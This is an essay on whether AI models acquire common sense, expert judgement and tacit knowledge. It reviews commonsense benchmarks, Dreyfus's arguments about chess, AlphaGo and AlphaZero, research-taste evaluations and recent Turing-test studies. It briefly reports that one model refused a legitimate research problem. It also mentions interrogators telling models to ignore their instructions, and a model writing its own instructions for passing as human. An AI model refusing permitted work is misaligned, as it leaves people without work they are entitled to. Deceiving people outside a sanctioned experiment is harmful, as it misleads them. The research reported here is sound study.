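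Kocijan and colleagues had other reasons for doubt. Models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for their choice, and GPT-3 failed on an example from Charniak's 1972 work, which produced the birthday story. The researchers proposed that future tests should have models answer open questions about long documents, or carry out new tasks from spoken or written instructions. Millions of people have since used chatbots in roughly that way, although everyday use isn't scored.

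### Questions nobody had written before

The best way to deal with memorised answers is to write new questions, which a large group of researchers has done by hand. An earlier test, PIQA, gave a practical goal and two ways to achieve it, only one of which would work. *Global PIQA* (2025) extends the idea to 141 language varieties. More than 350 people from over 65 countries took part, mostly researchers writing in languages they speak. They chose questions that an average native speaker would probably get right, and more than half refer to local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture. Of the 146 groups of writers, 128 wrote their drafts without help from a language model. Groups that tried using models had to discard most of the results, and two that kept count used only 14.6 and 22 percent.

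This part of the test has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, with two possible answers each. A second part has 103 questions about matters such as the properties of objects, written in English with four possible answers each and translated into 131 varieties. The models tested in 2026 included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of these closed systems averaged more than 90 percent on both parts. Memorised schemas or tricks of English phrasing cannot easily explain these scores. Some of the question writers took ideas from recipe blogs and how-to pages, but a model that learned how to cook from recipe blogs learned it in the way this section describes.

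Models still do badly in some languages. The best model on the translated questions got only 33 percent in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, where guessing would give 25 percent. In Idoma, also spoken in Nigeria, the best score was 37 percent. The leading models answer the same everyday questions easily in English, so the main problem is that they handle these languages poorly, not that they lack knowledge of objects. When the researchers used Google's Gemini models to draft the translations, native speakers had to change an average of 25 characters per question across all languages, but 274 in Ekpeye.

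In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the best models scored 92 and 95 percent on the translated questions, but only 72 and 76 percent on questions that local writers wrote. The local questions may simply be harder, since each language has its own set, but the researchers took the drop as a sign that the models' cultural knowledge is weaker than their command of the language. That would fit the account of learning from text. A model can use what it learned about sugar and water in one language when it answers in another, but it can't do this with customs that few people have written about in any language.

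Other researchers have looked for questions that are easy for people but not for models. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a benchmark of the same name, which has 213 questions about space, time and social situations, many with a trick in the wording. Each has six possible answers, and the score is the average of five attempts. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent.

An early version of the SimpleBench leaderboard listed OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7 percent. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4 percent. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on AI rankings. The title of SimpleBench's own site, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, was still accurate then. By September 8, people were no longer ahead. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a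 browser company's record of the leaderboard on that day, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5.

The lead over people is too small to mean much. Nine participants answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers the human average could easily be off by three points or more. Models are also prompted to choose "the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test full of tricks. But the rise from 42 percent to about 87 is far outside any such margin, and it came on questions chosen to defeat models.

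### Everyday errors that remain

*BrainBench* (March 2026) contains 100 brainteasers that it describes as trivially easy for people, sorted into 20 categories that each target a particular kind of mistake. The best of eight leading models got 80.3 percent, and the average in the hardest categories was about 40 percent. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year. The paper's explanation for the errors is less likely to become outdated. It found that the models had the knowledge they needed, but relied on associations that are right in most situations and wrong in the ones the questions describe.

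In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is five. In a small test from June 2026, the blogger 3h4x (2026), in the post *Claude Fable 5*, changed the puzzle so that the bat simply costs a dollar, which makes 10 cents correct. Claude Opus 4.8 answered five cents on all three attempts, while the newer Claude Fable 5 answered 10 cents each time. Both models avoided two other traps in the same test.

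Opus's mistake comes from the same process that gives models their common sense. Training leads a model to produce whatever usually follows similar text, and after text that looks like the bat-and-ball puzzle, the answer is nearly always five cents. This usually helps, but it fails when someone changes a detail that matters and leaves the question looking the same. The critics who complained of shortcuts were describing a real weakness, but it is limited to particular questions and can't explain a score of 90 percent on thousands of new questions about daily life in dozens of languages.

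More training in careful reasoning doesn't always cure such errors. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to work through a problem at length before answering, often by practising on mathematics and programming. Researchers at Keio University tested such models on the inferences people draw in ordinary conversation, many of which aren't valid in formal logic. For example, if a father says "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn", his daughter will assume that she gets nothing if she doesn't, although his words don't logically imply it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) reports that reasoning models often did worse where everyday inference departs from formal rules. When prompted to think step by step, some models without this training did better than comparable reasoning models. Extra instructions gave the researchers only limited control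 over how the models reasoned.

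## Can a machine acquire a skill that experts cannot put into rules?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus believed that people learn a skill by starting from crude rules and gradually stop needing them. They thought that AI researchers had this order backwards. On the usual view, people work up from particular cases to general principles, so an expert must be the person with the best principles. In his 1998 Houston lecture, Hubert Dreyfus described five stages of learning, with examples from driving and chess.

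| Stage | How the person decides | Driving | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows strict rules about features that anyone can observe | Change gear when the speedometer reads 10 | Exchange pieces whenever their point values favour you |
| Advanced beginner | Follows looser maxims about things that take experience to notice | Change up when the engine is straining | Avoid a cramped pawn structure |
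| Competent | Chooses a goal and a plan, and ignores whatever has no bearing on them | On an exit ramp, think about the road surface and forget the passengers' comfort | During an attack on the king, disregard losses on the other side of the board |
| Proficient | Sees the goal at once, but still works out part of how to reach it | Feels that the car is going too fast for the ramp | Sees that now is the time to attack the king |
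| Expert | Acts without working anything out | Just drives | Considers one move, the right one |

From the competent stage onwards, learners feel responsible for the outcome, so risk, hope and threat affect what they notice. As evidence for the last stage, expertise, Dreyfus said that a grandmaster can still play good chess while doing mathematics in his head, which ought to prevent him from reasoning about the game. The rules an expert gives an engineer come from the first two stages, so Dreyfus expected the resulting program to perform only as well as a beginner.

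The Dreyfus brothers could be right that experts don't follow rules and still be wrong about what a rule-based program can do, because it might get expert results in some other way. In the lecture, Dreyfus allowed that two expert systems had succeeded, DENDRAL in chemical analysis and MYCIN in diagnosing infections. He said they succeeded because their fields were narrow and needed no common sense. But narrowness doesn't explain how rules taken from specialists could produce more than a beginner's performance. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists rated the drugs that MYCIN and Stanford doctors chose for ten patients, without knowing which choices were MYCIN's. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 percent of the time, and no doctor's more than 62.5 percent.

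Ten cases on paper are a small part of medicine, and the only measure of quality was other specialists' opinions. Board games are a cleaner test because somebody wins and because they leave out the physical side of a skill like driving, which has given machines more trouble.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

In a 1965 report for RAND, Dreyfus wrote that a chess program by the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice. The game took place in October 1960 and lasted 35 moves. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) identified this sentence as the origin of a popular story that Dreyfus declared in the 1960s that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. By 1997 Newsweek had turned his description of one game into that prediction about all computers. In the popular story, Dreyfus then lost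 to a computer himself.

In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) recalls with some relish that he arranged the game. A computing newsletter printed the moves beside a line from Dreyfus's RAND report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and had made no prediction. Papert wondered whether Dreyfus would have written the line if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

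The argument resumed thirty years later, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The next day Dreyfus appeared on live television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had called chess a formal game from the beginning, and that of course a computer could in principle play it at world-champion level.

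Martin and Williams checked the 1965 report and concluded that Dreyfus never held that computers would always play chess badly. Dreyfus says there that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and explicit rules, and he treats chess as such a problem. He also lists chess in a table of "uncomputable games", because no computer could in practice run through all the possibilities.

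That verdict is fair about what Dreyfus thought possible in principle, but it is generous about his forecast. In other passages from the same report, which Papert quotes, Dreyfus put chess in one of two classes of activity where "significant developments" would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example. He wrote that remaining optimistic in the face of recent difficulties "borders on self-delusion". Deep Blue was a digital computer with hundreds of specially designed chips, and its design did not resemble a brain. Dreyfus didn't make the claim popularly attributed to him, but his practical forecast about digital computers and chess was wrong.

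### Nim, checkers and chess

Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination. A computer could play a game perfectly by tracing every possible line to its end. This is easy in tic-tac-toe but hopeless in chess, because there are at least 10^120 possible games, according to a 1950 estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon.

Some games, such as nim, have a mathematical shortcut that makes looking ahead unnecessary, but nobody has found one for chess. In nim, two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take any number from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold three, four and five matches, which in binary are 011, 100 and 101. From left to right, the columns contain two, one and two 1s. A player can win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column, here by taking two matches from the row of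 three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. The opponent then has to change one row, which makes at least one count odd, and the first player can make them all even again. When no matches remain, every count is zero, which is even, so the player who keeps the counts even takes the last match. A computer called Nimrod used this method instead of looking ahead when it played nim at the 1951 Festival of Britain.

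The remaining option was to use rules of thumb. Shannon suggested that a program could examine only the forceful moves and ignore the pointless ones, as good players do, and programmers tried to collect rules for telling them apart. Shannon saw that such rules hold only if other things are equal. Giving up a queen for a pawn is usually foolish, but sometimes it wins the game. Dreyfus argued that knowing when to break the rule is a large part of being an expert, and that experts can't state this knowledge in further rules. The rules about birthday presents failed for the same reason. He concluded that chess was beyond computers in practice, because they had no shortcut, couldn't trace every line and lacked adequate rules of thumb.

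Papert thought that Dreyfus had mistaken a difference of degree for one of kind. Dreyfus counted checkers as a game that computers could calculate, and chess as one that they couldn't. But no computer could trace every line in checkers either. In both games, a program can only look a certain number of moves ahead and estimate who stands better. A checkers player has about seven legal moves on average and a chess player about 30, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 118,000 lines in checkers and 729 million in chess. How far ahead a program can look depends on the machine's speed. Papert complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from "the puny machines of the first decade".

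### How Deep Blue won

Martin and Williams think the argument overlooks an option. A program can use records of how experts have played, without the experts having to explain themselves. Deep Blue's memory held 700,000 games by strong players. When the position on the board had occurred in one of them, the program checked which moves people had played, how often, how strong those players were and how the games ended, and it gave a bonus to moves with a good record. If a move's record was good enough, Deep Blue could play it without any calculation. Records of a grandmaster's moves include the exceptions that the grandmaster would recognise but a rule of thumb leaves out. Martin and Williams say it would not be far wrong to call this store of games an early large language model.

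The comparison overstates the role of the stored games. In a 2002 paper, Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described the database as a way to nudge the machine towards accepted opening theory. It could do little more, because it worked only when the same position had occurred before, and most chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played. From then on, Deep Blue relied on search. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, so it could get through Papert's 729 million in a few seconds. It scored positions by checking for about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file, and its builders had set most of the weights for these by hand.

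Deep Blue won mainly with rules of thumb, the method Dreyfus had considered a dead end. Its rules could be cruder than a grandmaster's judgement because the program also looked ahead. A rule that heavily penalises losing a queen does little harm if the program finds that it wins the queen back three moves later. Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a program has to pick out promising moves as well as a person does. His account of people may still be correct, since Kasparov wasn't examining 100 million positions a second.

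The Dreyfus brothers had also given some thought to using records. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) discusses Simon's suggestion that experts remember tens of thousands of situations along with the responses that worked. The brothers objected that a new situation is rarely the same as an old one. A program would need a measure of similarity and a way to combine old cases that point to different responses, and nobody knew what these should be. Deep Blue's builders avoided this problem by requiring an exact match, so the recorded games helped only in the opening.

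Dreyfus's treatment of checkers was out of date by 1998. In his Houston lecture that year, he used Arthur Samuel's checkers program to show that expertise may consist of an endless number of special cases. He said that after 35 years of work on its rules, the program could challenge a good amateur but couldn't match an expert. But another program, Chinook, had taken a world title in 1994. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta had built it from search, hand-adjusted rules of thumb and a library of solved endings. Chinook's opponent, Marion Tinsley, had hardly lost a game in forty years, and he withdrew from the match because of illness after six draws.

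In 2007 Schaeffer's team solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out the result of all of the about 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play they needed reached those positions. They had to examine only a tiny fraction of the 5 × 10^20 possible positions.

### Judgement that nobody wrote down

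Deep Blue's method was of little use in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, so the number of possible sequences grows much faster than in chess, and programmers never wrote good rules for deciding who is ahead. Strong players talk about "good shape" but often can't explain it much further. Go is the board game most likely to depend on the kind of skill the Dreyfus brothers described.

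DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its developers first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs to predict the move the human player chose. The network then played against versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more probable. A second network learned to estimate each side's chance of winning from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo still looked ahead, using the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the positions they led to.

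AlphaGo is a much stronger example than Deep Blue of the option missing from Dreyfus's argument. Its network stores what it learns in its weights, so it can respond to a position that has never occurred before. Programmers don't have to define which old positions count as similar, because the network learns this during training.

DeepMind then removed human games from the training. AlphaZero, introduced in December 2017, started with only the rules of the game and random weights. It played against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusted the network to better predict the result and to favour moves that had proved good when it looked ahead. It surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000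 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million or so, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine. Programmers had been unable to get rules for making such choices from grandmasters.

AlphaZero looks ahead, whereas the expert at Dreyfus's fifth stage considers only one move. But strong play doesn't require looking ahead. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to judge chess moves from the current position alone, using Stockfish's evaluations as the right answers, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people.

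The brothers were more open to this possibility than Dreyfus's reputation suggests. In 1992 they saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why neural networks should fail at chess, where human needs and social training matter little. They described the method that later worked, which strengthens a network's connections after successful responses and weakens them after unsuccessful ones. They thought it was too early to assess this method, but they had doubts about it because a network has so many adjustable weights that many different settings will fit tens of thousands of examples equally well and then give different answers for the next case.

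Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrated this with a story, which they called a legend, about an army that trained a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network worked on the first set of photographs but failed on the next. The army had photographed the trees with tanks on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. They concluded that a network would have to start with the subject's rules and concepts, as a human beginner does, and only then learn from many cases.

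AlphaZero never had a beginner's stage of that kind. It started with the rules for legal moves but no maxims about cramped pawns or the value of a queen. It could do without them partly because it had tens of millions of games to learn from, while the brothers were thinking of tens of thousands of cases. Playing against itself also helped, because when the network misjudged a type of position, it tended to lose from there, and training on those losses corrected the error.

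Their worry about odd generalisations has some support, though. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a plan that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a danger that a competent human player would have noticed. The program played ordinary games far better than any person, but it had evidently not learned quite the same concepts as human players.

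### Choosing experiments

Dreyfus had made an exception for formal domains such as board games. Researchers' sense of which problems to work on and which experiments to run is much less formal. They call it taste, and they usually acquire it by working with someone who has it.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of this skill, deciding which experiment to run next on a given problem and what to conclude from the result. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and protecting models against malicious prompts. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs it and reports back. Programming skill therefore makes little difference, and laboratory know-how is not tested. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

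Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A model's score is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that takes 20 hours where the expert took 40 scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 over the seven problems it didn't refuse to work on, though with so few problems the true figure could be between about 1.2 and 4.4. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

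The model won without any new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model sort 540 final entries by originality, and it found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts also found none. The human entries contained no inventions either. About 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent followed an existing recipe and 8 percent changed part of a known method. The test therefore shows that models can choose and combine known methods well, but not how they compare with people at inventing new ones.

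Experts were still better at accounting for chance variation in results. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In the attempts that the researchers read, the strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

In the main test, the experts and the models could see a score for each attempt. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran the models without showing them the score or explaining how it worked. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the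 hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which was often a poor guide.

### Judging proposals

Two months earlier, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) removed the score altogether and asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the researchers used the judgement of experienced people in the field as the right answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers estimated that another expert would agree on 77 percent. Almost all the other models were indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

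The experts had trouble as well, with an estimated agreement of only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals with one another. Agreement rose to 68 percent when the researchers counted only judgements that people had made after a discussion and felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent when they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. These are sensible ways to find questions that have an answer, but they mean that the 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases. A model that disagrees with the experts may also occasionally be right, and there is no result to show it.

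Some of the models' trouble may come from how the test presents the proposals. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each one stuck to it. But other tests of judgement without a result to learn from have had similar outcomes. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests whether models recognise corrections that people made, by having them choose between two plans at a turning point in a research project. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 59.5 percent of the time with the project's records and 63.7 percent without them. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six leading models propose experiments and rank them. Their first choices were better than a random pick, but there was no good evidence that they were better than the experiment the model had written down first.

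*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models made from papers available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell well short of matching the researchers' concrete approaches. This mismatch is weaker evidence of poor judgement, since a good idea may be one that nobody else had that year.

Work by Anthropic makes it unlikely that models simply don't understand AI safety. AI agents there developed methods for reducing ten measurable faults in other models, and 28 experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, tried to do the same. The agents' best methods worked better than the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their methods. The subject is the same as in *TASTE*, but here an agent can check whether a method worked by measuring the fault again. Hall and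 Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Whether experts can explain a skill is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can learn it. Go players can say very little about how they recognise good shape, and machines far surpass them. Safety researchers can give reasons for preferring a proposal, and discussion brought their views closer together, yet models predict their preferences poorly. It matters much more whether the learner can find out quickly and easily that it was wrong. AlphaZero got this feedback at the end of every game. Someone who backs a research proposal may wait years for a result, and even a disappointing one doesn't show that the rejected proposal would have done better.

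Machines can also learn from recorded human judgements when there is no result to check, as AlphaGo's network did by learning to predict amateurs' moves. But the network had about 30 million positions to learn from, and nobody has collected expert judgements of research proposals on anything like that scale (*TASTE* has 92).

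## Is tacit knowledge missing from written text?

AlphaGo could learn from amateurs because someone had recorded their moves. Kapor thought most human knowledge leaves no such record, which was one of his main reasons for betting Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to the Long Bets website entry, Kapor's *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if he wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

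### The test and the wager's rules

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often. In the usual modern version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

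Many later Turing tests have lasted five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not make this the standard for passing.

Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on a much harder test. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, three judges interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, so one trial involves 24 hours of conversation, and a session has at least three trials. The judges must not know the human candidates, and all four candidates may invent their life stories. A three-person committee chooses the judges and settles the details. Kapor and Kurzweil each fill one seat, and those two members choose the third.

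To pass, the computer must get at least two of the three judges to call it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking makes the test demanding even for a perfect impersonator. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and each picks one of the four at random as the machine, each has a 3/4 chance of picking a human. The chance that at least two of the three judges do so is 3 × (3/4)² × 1/4 + (3/4)³, or 84 percent. But if the judges also rank the candidates at random, the computer meets the ranking requirement only somewhat more than half the time. The rules don't specify how many of the trials it has to pass. Kurzweil may call extra sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money for them.

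### Kapor's argument and Kurzweil's reply

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or win the quiz show Jeopardy!, because both depend on remembering facts. IBM's Watson did win Jeopardy! in 2011. He was less worried about the Turing test, because the judge can ask about anything people experience. He imagined the machine facing "a smart judge bent on exposing it", who asks how things smell and taste, or how it feels to live among other people. He thought the judge would be able to identify a machine that had only read books, because people learn such things from experience and leave most of them unwritten.

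Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, called this Kapor's "most compelling argument" and agreed that most experience is not book learning. But he expected machines to have real or virtual bodies, as he had told Brooks, and to learn by talking with people and watching a great deal of human interaction over the web. He also thought a machine would have to be more intelligent than people to pass the test, since keeping up an invented life story is harder than describing a real one.

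So neither man expected books to be enough. Kapor's conclusion doesn't follow, though, because writers can reveal things they never state, such as the size of an apple. His argument is weaker still because the judge in his test sees only typed messages. The judge can use a piece of tacit knowledge to catch the machine only if it affects what people type, and in that case their existing writing should show its effects too. Kapor could still be right if those effects are too faint to learn from, or if they appear only in answers to questions that people rarely discuss in writing.

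### What people know and can't tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi argued that they rely on the details of the face without noticing them, while attending to whose face it is. In the same way, someone feeling their way with a stick relies on the pressure in their palm while attending to the objects the stick touches.

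His best-known example is the bicycle, which he discussed in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. In modern notation, the radius of the curve that balances a lean of angle θ is

*r = v² / (g tan θ)*

where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres at 5 metres a second and about 58 metres at 10 metres a second. Cyclists steer roughly in line with this formula, but hardly any of them know it, and memorising it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

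The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that Polanyi's term covers three things, which he called relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Which of them a judge is asking about matters to Kapor's argument.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. They may be keeping it secret or may not realise that anyone needs it. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Text can supply much of this kind of knowledge, because one author may mention what another leaves out, and a beginner's question on a web forum may prompt an expert to explain what the manual's writer took for granted. A model trained on all these sources can combine the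 information in them. But it can't learn a detail from text if everyone who knows it keeps quiet, or if nobody has noticed that it matters.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collins didn't think it was beyond machines. People can't ride by applying the formula for balancing because they can't calculate quickly enough, but a machine with fast sensors and motors could. Cyclists have written a great deal about how riding feels, how beginners fall off and what helps, but this writing doesn't record the small wrist movements that keep a bicycle up. A model can learn from it to talk like a cyclist without being able to ride, and a judge in the wager can test only how it talks.

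Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. To ride a bicycle in traffic, for example, a cyclist needs balance but also has to know what drivers in that city expect, which differs between countries and changes over time. People keep up by living among others. Collins considered this the hardest kind of tacit knowledge for machines because he thought they would have to become members of a society to acquire it, although he disagreed with Dreyfus about how much of a body that requires. Yet writing is a social activity too, in which people argue, flirt, apologise and make jokes. Training text should therefore contain a good deal of collective knowledge about groups that write a lot, but less about other groups and nothing about customs that arise after a model's training ends.

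### Language models take the test

In a Turing test reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 percent of games and LLaMa-3.1, which had learned from text without pictures or sound, in 56 percent.

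The full results appeared in May 2026. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games played by 284 people, who were either undergraduates at one university or paid participants recruited online. To check that the interrogators were trying, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which fooled interrogators in 23 percent of games. In earlier experiments of this form, interrogators had identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

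The successful models had been told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When told only to convince the interrogator, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent of games and LLaMa-3.1 won 38 percent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen commented that the models could appear human but seemed less able to work out how to do so. Kapor had predicted a different weakness. The short description of an introverted young person contained almost nothing about how things taste or feel, so the models must have learned what they said about such things elsewhere.

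In half the games, the interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Questions about human experience and the weather were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried this. They also tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. In these games, a gap in knowledge was more often a sign of a person, whereas Kapor had expected such gaps to give the computer away.

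A typical five-minute game had only eight messages, and a cautious witness can get through that with small talk. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, with a median of 44 messages per game across the two conversations. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human in 59 percent of games. LLaMa-3.1 stayed at 56 percent. The extra time helped interrogators identify the simple chatbot ELIZA, which dropped to 17 percent, but not the language models.

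### Finns and rock climbers

Collins and his colleagues had been using a similar game since the 2000s to test whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. Collins once played it himself, after years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves. Nine physicists compared his written answers with those of a real specialist. Seven couldn't decide between them, and two thought Collins was the specialist. He had never done such physics, so he had learned to talk like a specialist from conversation.

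Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, used the game to test ChatGPT 5.2 in Finland. They expected the model to fail because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier games, even the children of Somali immigrants, who had grown up in Finland, had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority, which makes the game a good test of collective tacit knowledge.

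The model passed, with judges reaching 17 correct and 16 incorrect final verdicts in 36 games. The other three verdicts were too unsure to count either way. Judges did worst when they relied on language. In the 23 exchanges where they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. In the 14 exchanges where they looked for evidence that the respondent had a body and was in a physical place, they did no better than chance.

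Segersven and Henttonen also had the model write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it. They described the experiment to it, and the instructions it wrote included making small mistakes, forgetting details and not being too agreeable. By 2026, a model could work out for itself at least part of what it takes to seem human, although the researchers did help it match the length of the real person's answer by telling it how long that answer was.

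The judges questioned the model less thoroughly than the length of the games, 30 to 100 minutes, suggests. The typical game had only five questions, and each participant was judging one pair of respondents while answering another judge's questions. The sample is also small. The shares of right and wrong verdicts differed by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 33 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ability among the judges to spot the model.

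The best evidence for Kapor's view comes from a study of rock climbers. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) let experienced climbers ask whatever they thought would expose a machine. ChatGPT-4 handled climbing slang and facts well and passed in several areas of conversation, but its answers about bodily experience exposed it. It could not speak convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor had predicted this would happen when a knowledgeable judge asked about physical life. But this was a pilot study of a model two generations older than those in the latest tests, and the failure may have come from that model's general blandness. Climbers often write about fear, so models do have text about it to learn from.

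Human judges still have an advantage when they can hear the candidate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), they classified about 73 percent of spoken dialogues correctly. Speech depends on timing and tone, which writing mostly leaves out, but the wager excludes speech.

### Where the wager stands

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of the wager.

| Test | Length | Judges | Result |
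|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first experiments | 5 minutes for two conversations at once | Students and paid online participants | GPT-4.5 chosen as human in 73% of games |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | 15 minutes for two conversations at once | Paid online participants | GPT-5 chosen as human in 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, usually about five questions | Volunteers in Finland | 17 verdicts right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
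| Kapor and Kurzweil's wager | 2 hours for each candidate | Three people chosen by a committee | Deadline at the end of 2029 |

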